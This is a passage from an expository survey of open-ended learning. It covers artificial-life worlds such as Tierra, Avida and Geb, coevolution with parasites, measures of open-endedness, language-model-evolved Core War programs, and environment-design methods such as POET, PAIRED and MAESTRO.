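Self-play needs a rule that decides who has won, and training against a league also needs someone to choose the opponents. Researchers in *artificial life*, a field that builds lifelike systems in software, have tried to do without both. They put programs that can copy themselves into a world with limited resources. Copying is imperfect, so the copies vary, and a variant that leaves more copies than its rivals becomes more common:

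x′ᵢ = xᵢ · wᵢ / w̄

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, x′ᵢ is its share one generation later, wᵢ is the average number of copies each member of the type leaves, and w̄ is the average for the whole population. A type that leaves 10% more copies than everything else grows from 1% of the population to half of it in about 48 generations, even though nobody scores it. Because wᵢ depends on which other types are present, a type that spreads changes the conditions for the others.

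Learning by selection is slower than reinforcement learning, which can adjust a policy after every batch of moves. A self-copying program either leaves copies or doesn't, and that outcome gives little information about which of its instructions helped.

### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray thought the lack of a score was worth that drawback. He argued that if a simulator picks the parents by fixed criteria, evolution can find only what the criteria allow, whereas programs free of such criteria will find ways to exploit one another that no designer would think of. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, the world he built to test this.

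Tierra is a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which can only copy itself:

1. It searches memory for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its size.
2. It asks for a free block of memory of that size.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
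4. It divides. The daughter gets a processor of its own, and the mother starts on another copy.

In Tierra, the original program takes 839 steps to make its first copy of itself and 813 to make each later one. Programs take turns running for a short slice of time, and they compete for processor time and memory much as organisms compete for energy and space. Once memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper removes programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that make errors are removed sooner. Tierra also flips a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and more rarely elsewhere in memory.

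Programs in Tierra cannot write over each other's memory, but they can read and run each other's code. A program also finds its own routines by searching for a pattern rather than going to a fixed address. These two rules made parasites possible. In one case, a single flipped bit turned the marker of a program's copying routine into an end marker, so the mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced a daughter without the routine. The daughter searched for the missing routine, found a neighbour's and used that. Parasites copied faster than their hosts because they were shorter, but they could not reproduce if hosts became scarce, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

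Hosts then evolved resistance. In some runs, programs of 79 instructions came to dominate, and the 45-instruction parasite died out among them, but a 51-instruction descendant of that parasite could live off them. Other hosts became *hyper-parasites*. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they kept control of its processor and used it to copy themselves. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. That population evolved 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to similar programs. Cheats of 27 instructions later invaded by placing themselves between the cooperating neighbours.

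Ray had designed none of these relationships, so Tierra is good evidence that competition for space and time can generate new problems without a list of tasks. Parasites also preserved variety. When Ray ran 20 sizes of host together with mutation switched off, 8 sizes survived. When he added one kind of parasite, 15 survived.

Novelty was harder to sustain. In long runs that favoured neither large nor small programs, program sizes stayed around 80 instructions while the system executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Sizes then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million executed instructions. Periods of stability and rapid change kept alternating, but Ray had not seen a community settle outside this range by the end of his longest run, at 2.86 billion executed instructions. Two communities died out after their programs grew so long that almost every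 copy contained an error.

Larger programs were not more complex, according to Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*. He counted how much of a program matters to its behaviour:

complexity = length − log₃₂(number of programs of that length that behave identically)

The base is 32 because Tierra has 32 instructions. A position where any instruction would work adds nothing to a program's complexity. Standish judged behaviour by how pairs of programs affected each other, and found 26 distinct types in a run of six billion instructions. The ancestor had a complexity of about 70. A program that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions was five times longer, at 397 instructions, but had a complexity of about 34, meaning it contained half as much working code. Standish accepts that real complexity may take longer to build up, but reports a common view that such systems soon exhaust a fairly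 simple environment.

According to *Creativity in Evolution*, new and successful programs can keep appearing in worlds like Tierra, but the kinds of innovation are restricted. Parasitism, resistance and cheating in Tierra are all ways of getting code copied, and programs there have nothing else to be good at.

### Bodies, brains and neighbours

Karl Sims's 1994 creatures had much more to be good at, since they evolved blocky bodies, joints and the neural circuits that moved them in a simulated physical world. They did not simply live or die, however. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube, and a short contest gave each a score. If creature 1 finished at distance d₁ from the cube and creature 2 at distance d₂, creature 1 scored:

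f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

The program then bred the highest scorers. Some creatures learned to reach for the cube, some to cover it, and others to shove the opponent away. Sims's work shows that one simple contest can produce varied bodies and tactics, but the method is closer to self-play with evolution as the training algorithm than to Tierra.

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, from the same year, had no contest, and its agents saw through simulated eyes, learned during their lives, and could eat, fight and mate. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026) cites predation and cooperation among the behaviours that developed. Yaeger had to begin runs with a conventional score, because random agents die before they reproduce, and he dropped it once a population could sustain itself. In one early run, parents lost no energy when giving birth, and a lineage evolved that stayed in one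 place, mated and ate its offspring. Even without an explicit score, a world's rules implicitly reward some behaviours over others, so a mistake in them can be as harmful as a mistake in a reward.

In 2008, Yaeger and two colleagues compared Polyworld with a version in which survival was random. They found that selection sometimes increased the complexity of the agents' neural networks, but under other conditions kept it steady. Selection need not favour cleverer behaviour if agents already have an adequate way to survive.

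Alastair Channon's Geb goes furthest in making other creatures the main challenge. Its creatures live on a grid, where they move, turn, and mate with and kill one another. Their neural networks grow from their genes, so mutations can add new structure. Geb contains little besides the creatures, so it directly tests whether other creatures alone can keep evolution going.

Charles Ofria and others developed Avida from Tierra's design. Each program in Avida has its own memory and gets extra energy for solving logic problems. The table shows how much is left to selection in each world.

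| World | What evolves | What decides who reproduces | Main source of new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Self-copying code | Speed of copying and avoiding removal | Other programs |
| Sims's creatures | Bodies and neural circuits | Score in a contest over a cube | The opponent |
| Polyworld | Neural networks and some bodily traits | Finding food and mates, after a scored start | Food and other agents |
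| Geb | Neural networks | Mating without being killed first | Other creatures |
| Avida | Self-copying code | Speed of copying, multiplied by rewards for logic | A list of nine functions |

### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how evolution produces features too complex to arise in one step. The target was EQU, a function that compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Programs have only one logical instruction, *nand*, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five *nand* operations, correctly combined, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

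Programs received extra energy for performing any of nine functions. Performing a function that needs at least n *nand* operations multiplied a program's energy by 2ⁿ, so the simplest functions doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards were multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions ran about 33 million times faster, for its length, than one that performed none.

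Lenski and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but do no logic, and let it evolve for the equivalent of about 16,000 generations of the ancestor:

| Functions that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve, but some of them had to be rewarded. Populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they produced an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million in populations rewarded for all nine functions.

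The researchers could also replay every mutation. In one population, EQU appeared at the 111th change in the line of descent, and the program that first performed it needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so. The mutation just before had destroyed a simpler function, cutting fitness to less than half the parent's. When the researchers reversed that mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. So selection reached its most complex result partly through a harmful mutation, which a method that kept only improvements would have discarded.

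In this experiment, the designers chose nine tasks and gave larger rewards for harder ones, which is a curriculum except that the tasks had no set order. The experiment therefore shows almost the opposite of what it is sometimes taken to prove, that complex abilities evolve without anyone specifying tasks. Lenski and colleagues answer the charge that they "stacked the deck" by saying that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a good answer for biology, but it doesn't explain where the steps would come from in a world where nobody had put them.

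#### Parasites in place of graded rewards

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, tested whether other organisms could supply the steps toward harder functions. They removed the larger rewards for harder functions, and a host could obtain resources by performing any one of the nine. A parasite could infect a host if the two shared a function, and an infection took 80% of the host's processor time.

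EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. This wasn't a simple arms race, because a harder function does not automatically protect a host from parasites with easier ones. Individual parasites came to perform four or five functions, including ones that hosts had abandoned. This kept hosts from escaping by going back to old functions, which would have led both sides to cycle through the same ones. The functions that could still protect a host were mostly harder.

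The parasites thus served the same role as the pools of past opponents in self-play. To test this, the researchers removed the memory by keeping only a single successful mutant at each turn, and hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. They also tried parasites that had stopped evolving halfway through an earlier run, and a recording of the whole changing parasite population, which could not respond to the new hosts. In both cases, hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts facing parasites that evolved in response to them.

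This is some of the best evidence for the autocurriculum, since hosts learned more from parasites that responded to them than from a replay of the same parasites. However, the parasites replaced only the graded rewards. The designers still chose the nine functions and made each one a way to get food, and hosts that perform EQU have no harder function left to learn.

### Measuring whether evolution stays open-ended

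Size, variety and complexity can each rise while the others stand still, so researchers need to decide what continued progress means. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed counting innovations that last. Their reasoning is that a useless new type soon disappears, while a useful one persists. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, give each type i a counter aᵢ that rises by 1 for every time step in which the type exists, and calculate three quantities:

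- Diversity, D: the number of types present.
- Mean activity: Σ aᵢ / D, the average age of the types present.
- New activity: the same sum divided by D, but only over types that have just lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful.

Some useless types last a long time by luck. To find out how long, the researchers run a *neutral shadow*, a second population in which births and deaths happen at the same moments as in the real one, but the individuals that reproduce or die are picked at random. Suppose types in the shadow rarely last more than 50 steps, and the real world contains three types aged 10, 60 and 500. Diversity is 3 and mean activity is 190. The type aged 10 may still be surviving by luck, but the one aged 60 has just passed the 50-step threshold, so it contributes 60/3 = 20 to new activity.

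Bedau and colleagues sort evolving systems into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive evolution | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2. Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3. Unbounded | keeps growing | positive | bounded |

In the third class, new useful types keep arriving and the number that coexist keeps growing. The fossil record of animal families belongs to this class. Echo, John Holland's simulated world in which agents fight, trade and mate, does not, although the researchers had thought it especially promising. The comparison is loose because it sets animal families against individual genotypes, and Bedau and colleagues note that a system's class can depend on the level counted. They also assume that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted, so they give the fossil record no shadow of its own.

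Geb was the first artificial system to reach the third class, as Channon reported in 2001, and it later passed a stricter version of the test. This is the strongest evidence that neighbours can be an endless source of problems. But the last of the toy models Maley built in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* also showed unbounded activity, by his account. He found this success underwhelming and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measures. The statistics measure whether new types last, so an endless supply of slightly different ways to do the same thing would satisfy them. Hughes and colleagues' definition is harder to satisfy in this way, because an observer would soon learn to predict minor variations.

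Channon later measured complexity directly. In results from 2019, the complexity of the most complex individuals in Geb stopped rising when he enlarged only the world or only the neural networks' size limit. When he enlarged both, maximum complexity kept rising as far as he could test, with some runs taking years. It rose only with the logarithm of their size, however, so each equal gain requires multiplying the population and the networks by the same factor again. Complexity in Geb may have no ceiling, but growth that slows like this is a poor route to human-like abilities unless something improves the rate.

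### Combining learning with selection

Animals both evolve and learn, and several projects since 2018 have tried to combine the speed of reinforcement learning with the pressure of selection.

Leibo and other DeepMind researchers proposed *Malthusian reinforcement learning* in 2018, naming it after Thomas Malthus's theory that populations grow when incomes rise. Agents learn by reinforcement in several separate places. Where a group earns a high average reward, its population grows, and crowding then reduces what each member can earn. This pushes agents to abandon strategies that used to work, as a rival's new strategy does in self-play. The method outperformed self-play in worlds that favour division of labour. As in nature, success creates new challenges, but the researchers tested the method only in small grid worlds and still wrote the reward for each.

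DeepMind used selection for a different purpose in a version of the video game Quake III, in which two teams try to capture each other's flag. Max Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) trained 30 agents in parallel on randomly generated maps, mostly matching agents of similar strength. A win comes too late in a game to guide learning well, so each agent had its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. Agents that lost too often were replaced by copies of better ones, with alterations that included the internal rewards. After about 450,000 games the agents beat strong human players, and two professional game testers who practised against one pair of them for 12 hours still won only a quarter of their games. Because of selection, people did not have to do the tedious work of weighting the intermediate rewards by hand. They still supplied the list of events and the definition of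 winning, and the agents became skilled at only one game.

Neural MMO rewards agents for surviving, but this isn't selection in Ray's sense. When an agent starves, its episode ends, but the policy it shares with other agents persists and learns from the failure. Suarez and colleagues found that larger populations explored more of the map. When they put agents from different training runs into the same world, those trained in larger populations did better. Groups that learned separately also spread out into different areas, apparently to avoid competition.

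#### Rewards based on shared genes

Most of these games have fixed teams, so an agent is either a full ally or a full enemy. Rosseau and colleagues replace teams with *inclusive fitness*, the biological principle that helping relatives can spread an organism's genes. Every agent has a string of genes, and h is the fraction that two agents have in common. An agent's reward becomes:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ + Σ h(i, j) · rⱼ, summing over all other agents j

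If helping takes c from the helper and gives b to the other agent, the helper's reward changes by hb − c, where h is the fraction of genes they share. Helping therefore increases the helper's reward if hb > c, which biologists call Hamilton's rule. If the agents share three of their four genes, h is 0.75, so when b is 2, helping is worthwhile for any c below 1.5.

Varying degrees of kinship allow alliances that are impossible with fixed teams. Suppose A shares 60% of its genes with B and with C, while B and C share only 20% with each other. If food becomes so scarce that agents benefit from helping only those who share more than 50% of their genes, A is an ally of both, and B and C are enemies. A might learn to mediate between them, or to join one against the other.

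The experiments were much simpler. In one, 64 agents with different genes played prisoner's dilemmas and learned separately how to treat each opponent. They cooperated with close relatives and defected against distant ones, switching about where Hamilton's rule predicts, and always defected when the reward didn't count relatives' payoffs. In the other, agents could not recognise one another, and cooperated more when they mostly met kin. Both results follow closely from the reward formula, so they confirm that the agents learn the behaviour it rewards, but they don't show an arms race or any growth in skill.

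Rosseau and colleagues plan to test that in Neural MMO, starting with a single agent that can give a quarter of its health and resources to produce an offspring. Mutations would create new kinds of agent, and there would be no fixed generations. *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula*, a 2022 abstract, described such a test as future work, and it was still future work in 2025.

### Programs that language models write

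Random mutation breaks most programs. Ray reduced this problem by designing a forgiving language for Tierra. A language model can write and edit code in ordinary languages, so its changes are more likely to work than random ones. Kumar and colleagues used one to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. Each warrior is written to make the others crash, for example by placing a fatal instruction where an opponent is about to run. Unlike Tierra's programs, warriors have no protected memory, so any warrior can overwrite any other.

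The method, Digital Red Queen, takes its name from a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is. It starts with one warrior and repeats these steps:

1. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors or edits existing ones.
2. Each candidate fights in a simulation that contains all the previous champions.
3. An archive keeps the best candidate of each style, judged by how much memory it uses and how many processes it starts.
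4. After many edits, the best candidate becomes the new champion, and the next round begins.

The score depends only on survival. In a battle of N warriors, N points are handed out evenly over time and divided among those still running. If one of two warriors kills the other halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser gets 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together these specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of the human warriors, but a single specialist managed only 27.9% on average, because it had learned only one strategy from facing a fixed opponent.

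The researchers then ran the full method 96 times from different starting warriors. The champions became more general, beating or tying with more human-written warriors that they had never faced. One of the best warriors beat 80% of them. Training against up to ten past champions instead of just the latest one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors loops by 77%, consistent with the effect of opponent pools in self-play. Within rounds, the search found weaker warriors when it had no archive of diverse styles.

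Progress slowed with every round, partly because after many rounds a new champion is only one opponent among many and barely changes the task. Champions from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed, although their code remained just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the independent evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. Convergence on one general-purpose strategy is useful for producing a robust warrior, but open-ended learning requires new strategies to keep appearing. They suggest letting many warriors evolve at once in a shared world, which would bring the method closer to Tierra.

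#### A ladder of human programs

In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested stronger language models on games from an annual programming competition at Tsinghua University, where contestants write programs to play a new game each year. They collected 12 of these games and 1,920 human programs. A model could read the rules, write a program, test it in 128 matches against opponents of its choice, and have it ranked against all the human programs up to 16 times. Only the model's code and notes changed, not the model itself.

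Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached first place in 6 of the 12 games. None of the seven models tested reached first in the other six, which mostly have longer rules. GLM-5.3, the one model studied in more detail, reached first place in four games and stopped. In five it improved but often made its program worse along the way, and in three it got stuck. Tripling the number of matches and rankings in four of the weaker games left two results unchanged and raised the other two from 26th to 19th place and from 9th to 6th.

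The choice of opponents mattered, as the argument about even matches predicts. In three games, GLM-5.3 did worst when it could test its program only against the four best human-written programs. It did better when it chose its own opponents, and in two of the games it did best when it climbed gradually from 30th place. In a game where it had got stuck, it reached 15th place by watching recordings of other players' matches, compared with 26th from its own matches.

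The human programs in this test never change, so the difficulty has an upper limit, unlike in an arms race. Yang and colleagues list changing opponents as future work. The competition itself does keep producing new challenges, but they come from its organisers, who invent another game every year.

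## What the world, memory and culture must add

The rules of a game determine which actions are possible, and so which strategies exist. Competition inside the game does not change the rules, so agents can only search among those strategies. One objection to the whole proposal is therefore that in a limited world, agents will soon find every strategy worth finding, and the arms race will stop. Baker and colleagues accepted this about hide-and-seek when they called its range of strategies bounded.

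Rich opponents can keep agents learning for a very long time, even in a simple world. The best examples are Go and Channon's Geb. Leibo and colleagues use Go to show how much an opponent adds to a simple world, and in Geb, complexity kept rising for as long as Channon could test it.

However, an agent trained only by playing Go learns only Go. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that no amount of coevolution on a fixed task, whether Go or pushing a rival off a platform, will produce an intelligence that can write poetry or invent mathematics. This version of the objection concerns the breadth of what agents learn, so a longer arms race doesn't answer it.

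### Easy paths and hard paths

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) considered how training environments affect the development of artificial general intelligence in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. He asked how much a generally intelligent agent would outperform a narrow one in a given environment, and how easily training could reach the general agent through small improvements. An environment might reward general intelligence more than anything else and still fail to produce it, if the early improvements all lead to specialised skills and training gets stuck there.

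Ngo's "easy paths hypothesis" is that many environments easily lead to general intelligence. His "hard paths hypothesis" is that such environments are rare, and designers will have to find out which features matter. He thought the second hypothesis deserved serious attention because researchers had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but in each case training produced an agent that was good at only that game.

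Human evolution shows that intelligence can arise in an environment nobody designed to produce it, but not how often this happens. Ngo argued that anyone who asks how often must have evolved somewhere that intelligence did arise, however rare such places are. This weakens the argument from evolution for easy paths to intelligence, even if rivalry was the main cause of human intelligence.

Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which another animal gets as many neurons as a human, without needing more energy or gaining weight, and its brain evolves for a hundred million years while its body stays the same. He expected that most species would acquire more narrow skills but never do advanced mathematics. Many are too solitary to need communication, or lack the limbs to use complex tools. Humans had large groups, long childhoods, cooperative hunting and dexterous fingers, among other traits,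 and he warned that general intelligence might have needed many of these at once. His list of features that might help included autocurricula, realistic simulations and human feedback.

One commenter objected that the lack of a good simulator had never held back progress on Go, and that researchers still had plenty of unsolved environments. Ngo answered that the objection was about progress on existing tasks, whereas he wanted to know whether different tasks would bring researchers closer to general intelligence. Another commenter pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had picked up many human-like concepts just by predicting text. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought, but doubted that text alone would teach a model to reason.

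Later language models reason far better than GPT-3, which is evidence against hard paths for systems trained on human writing. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* mostly dismisses the argument that better reinforcement learning environments will push AI progress above its existing trend. But neither point is much evidence about agents that start without human data, because human text already contains the results of human cooperation, rivalry and teaching. Agents in a simulated world would have to produce their own equivalent.

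### Worlds that change with the agents

One answer to the objection is to let the world change as well. POET keeps a set of up to 20 obstacle courses, each paired with an agent that controls a simulated two-legged walker. It starts with flat ground and repeats three steps:

1. It makes altered copies of courses that their walkers can already finish, for example with wider gaps or higher stumps. It discards copies that are too hard or too easy for the present walkers, and favours those least like earlier courses.
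2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It regularly tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker when another does better there.

The walkers never meet, so each one's opponent in this arms race is its course. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230. Wang, Lehman and colleagues trained new walkers directly on five courses that POET had solved, and the best score was 39.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so the new ones learned to stand still in front of the first serious obstacle.

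A hand-made curriculum did better, but it often succeeded only on the easiest of three classes of course. It started from flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards a course that POET had solved, with the same amount of training. When the researchers switched off the exchange of walkers between courses, POET solved no courses in the hardest class.

One exchange shows why this step matters. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on its knees. Its descendant on a course with small stumps kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. When the descendant moved back to the flat course, it walked upright and eventually scored 349. The original walker, after the same amount of further training on flat ground, was still on its knees and scored 309. A designer would probably not have thought of using stumps to teach walking on flat ground.

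POET stopped producing new courses after about 20,000 rounds because it could only vary a few types of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacles with a small neural network that sets the height of the ground at every point and can become more complex through mutation. Novelty also had to be measured without reference to stumps and gaps, so a course counts as new if the walkers rank in a new order on it. For example, a walker that holds one leg up wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but may come first among high stumps.

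With these changes, the system kept producing new courses and learning to solve them throughout runs of 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly after the first 30,000. Wang, Lehman and colleagues still expect this to end, because a walker can physically cross only so many kinds of ground. They attribute this limit to the obstacle-course world and regard the algorithm itself as arguably unbounded. They may be right, but the objection still holds, because people chose the walker's body, the physics and the reward for moving to the right, and changing the terrain can only teach the walker to walk.

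#### Regret as a measure of a useful world

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, made the builder of the world a learner too. If the builder's reward were simply the agent's failure, it could wall in the goal and make every maze impossible. Their method, PAIRED, prevents this by training three learners: the *protagonist*, which is the agent the researchers want to improve; the *antagonist*, a second agent that attempts the same mazes; and the *adversary*, which builds them. The adversary and the antagonist both try to maximise the protagonist's regret, and the protagonist tries to minimise it:

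regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

U is an agent's total discounted reward in that maze. In decision theory, regret is the difference between the best result available and the result a choice actually produced. Nobody knows the best possible result in a new maze, so the antagonist's result stands in for it. Suppose that reaching the goal sooner earns more, and that the adversary can build these four mazes:

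| Maze | Protagonist's reward | Antagonist's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One detour | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Long winding route | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would score equally well with any of the last three mazes. Under the regret objective, the impossible maze scores as low as the trivial one, and the highest score goes to the maze with one detour, which is the easiest maze the protagonist cannot yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to handle detours, the regret on that maze falls towards zero, and the adversary has to build the longer maze.

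Rewards vary between attempts, so both agents try each maze several times. PAIRED then estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's best. If the antagonist earns 0.8, 0 and 0, and the protagonist earns 0, 0.6 and 0, the estimated regret is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three learners reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly play their best response, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. When success and failure are clearly separate and some policy succeeds in every solvable maze, a policy with the smallest worst-case regret also succeeds in all of them. However, training may not reach that equilibrium, and the theorem covers only mazes the adversary can build.

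In experiments, PAIRED's mazes grew longer as the agents improved, while randomly built ones stayed the same length. When tested on mazes designed by people, the protagonists solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained by an adversary rewarded only for making them fail solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. These differences are large, but even PAIRED's agents failed most of the time.

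#### What later work found

Later researchers have mostly kept the idea of regret but struggled to measure it. Many methods do without an antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's own record. One common estimate is:

(1/T) Σ (R_max − V_t), summing over the T steps of an episode

R_max is the highest reward the agent has obtained in that world, and V_t is the reward it now expects from step t onwards. If the agent has never solved a world, R_max is low and so is the regret estimate, even though the agent's true regret may be as high as possible. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* calls such errors a fundamental challenge because they can lead to misleading worlds being chosen. This fits the finding by Rutherford and colleagues that common regret estimates follow the agent's success rate instead of its regret.

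Some researchers have responded by abandoning regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead selects worlds by p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail. Others have tried to estimate regret more accurately, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports substantially better results from a new estimate. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) finds that random worlds can work about as well as selected ones in simple settings, but not in complex ones. It also reports that selection tends to work best when agents train on some unselected worlds too. Adapting the world to the agent therefore helps, but less reliably than the theory of regret suggests.

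Neither POET nor PAIRED varies the opponent and the world together, which is what a full answer to the objection needs. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* presents a method that does, MAESTRO. It keeps a population of the agent's past versions and, for each of them, a store of the worlds in which the agent has the most regret against that opponent. The thesis shows why the two belong together with an invented game of three opponents and four worlds:

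| Regret against | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Separately picking the opponent and the world with the highest average regret gives opponent C in world 3, where the agent's regret is 0.4. The agent is weakest against opponent A in world 1, where its regret is 0.6, and neither average reveals this. In a shooting game, for instance, an empty arena may be hardest against an opponent that charges, and winding corridors against one that hides.

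MAESTRO outperformed six combinations of existing methods in a laser-tag game and a car race, on arenas and tracks that the agents had never seen. Its agents also beat specialists that had trained for as long on the test arena or track. Training on varied arenas and tracks thus made agents better even on particular ones. But every variation was within laser tag or car racing, so the results show greater robustness within a game but don't show whether agents would learn anything beyond it.

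### A memory that outlasts the learner

Leibo and colleagues saw another gap in their own theory. Other animals also have arms races, and autocurricula should affect them as strongly as they affect humans, yet no other species has accumulated inventions as humans have. The researchers attribute the difference to humans' exceptionally long cultural memory. A group that remembers old strategies and how to counter them need not cycle through them again, so later inventions can build on earlier ones.

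Pools of past opponents give self-play a simple memory, but memory only preserves innovations, so something else must keep producing them. Leibo and colleagues therefore describe two loops in which a growing population creates problems and culture preserves the solutions.

In the *cumulative culture loop*, a growing population competes for limited resources, so people benefit from finding new ways to make a living. People are good at copying, so useful inventions spread, more people survive, and the population grows again. A large population also retains knowledge better, since a craft is less likely to vanish when one master dies. The loop can continue until the environment cannot support more people and no invention raises that limit.

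The *self-domestication loop* also begins with group growth, which lets more people break rules and live off the efforts of others. Small-scale societies have often punished violent members together, sometimes by killing them. Over many generations this makes aggression rarer, much as breeding did when people turned wolves into dogs. Calmer people tolerate strangers better, which gives them more opportunity to develop communication and eventually language. Language helps a group agree on punishments and spread reputations through gossip, so the group can enforce more rules.

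These loops are hypotheses about human history, and Leibo and colleagues left open how to create them in a computer. The cumulative culture loop has some support from simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, in which knowledge outgrew what individuals could discover alone, but only when copying was very accurate. Sharing a world with rivals doesn't by itself make agents copy that accurately. The self-domestication loop depends on genes, language and punishment changing together and would be much harder to test.

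### Dilemmas that lead to further dilemmas

Cooperation can also generate new problems. In a *social dilemma*, each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone would be better off if all of them held back. Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra animal brings its owner 1 and does 5 worth of damage to the grass, which all ten share equally:

- One herder who adds an animal gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
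- If all ten do so, each of them ends up with 1 − 5 = −4.

No herder can prevent this alone. The group can agree on a fine of 1 per extra animal, which turns the gain of 0.5 into a loss of 0.5. Leibo and colleagues call such a system of rules or norms an *institution*, and regard it as an invention by the group. But somebody has to catch the offender. If that costs a herder 0.8, he saves only 0.5, his own share of the damage, and would rather leave the job to someone else. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. The herders can pay a watchman, but then they have to make sure that everyone contributes to his wages and that he does his work.

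Leibo and colleagues suggest that every solution to a social dilemma creates another dilemma somewhere else, without end. Some theorists have proposed ways to stop this regress, and Leibo and colleagues reply to three of them. Free-riding on punishment matters little when offences are rare and easy to spot, but monitoring often takes a lot of resources. Coordinated punishment spreads the burden, but people then have to put effort into coordinating. Those who punish can gain a good reputation as a reward, but this also gives people a reason to fake one.

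This is a better answer to the bounded-world objection than an arms race in a zero-sum game, because the agents change the rules they live under. A 2018 experiment on shared resources gives some evidence for the first step, because certain agents learned to punish others who took too much. However, nobody has shown the whole chain in a simulation, and Leibo and colleagues list formalising it as an open problem. The dilemmas in a long chain might also be very similar. The watchman poses much the same problem as the herders did, so a group that has solved it once may need few new ideas the next time. Simulated agents can also build only the institutions their available actions allow, so a world without contracts or a way to pay others will not produce a police force.

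### Innovations that build on one another

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) combine these ideas into one programme. They start with how data limits learning. A learner in a small, stable world settles into habits that keep producing the same experience, so it stops learning, and large language models can learn only from what their training data contain. They argue that such learners lack *compounding innovation*, in which using one discovery produces new experience from which agents make the next. They consider three kinds of social structure that might supply it.

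Living side by side creates competition for resources and arms races. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think this is not enough by itself, because crowding pushes agents to look for unused resources but often leaves them unable to reach cooperative solutions. They also cite the spinning-top account, which holds that experience in two-player zero-sum games becomes less varied as skill rises. They conclude that compounding innovation appears possible only outside such games.

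Lasting relationships let agents recognise one another, form alliances and copy successful members of their group. But if inventing takes a lot of effort and imitating takes little, imitators do better than inventors, so agents invent less and there is less worth copying. Copying alone also cannot add behaviour that no agent has yet shown.

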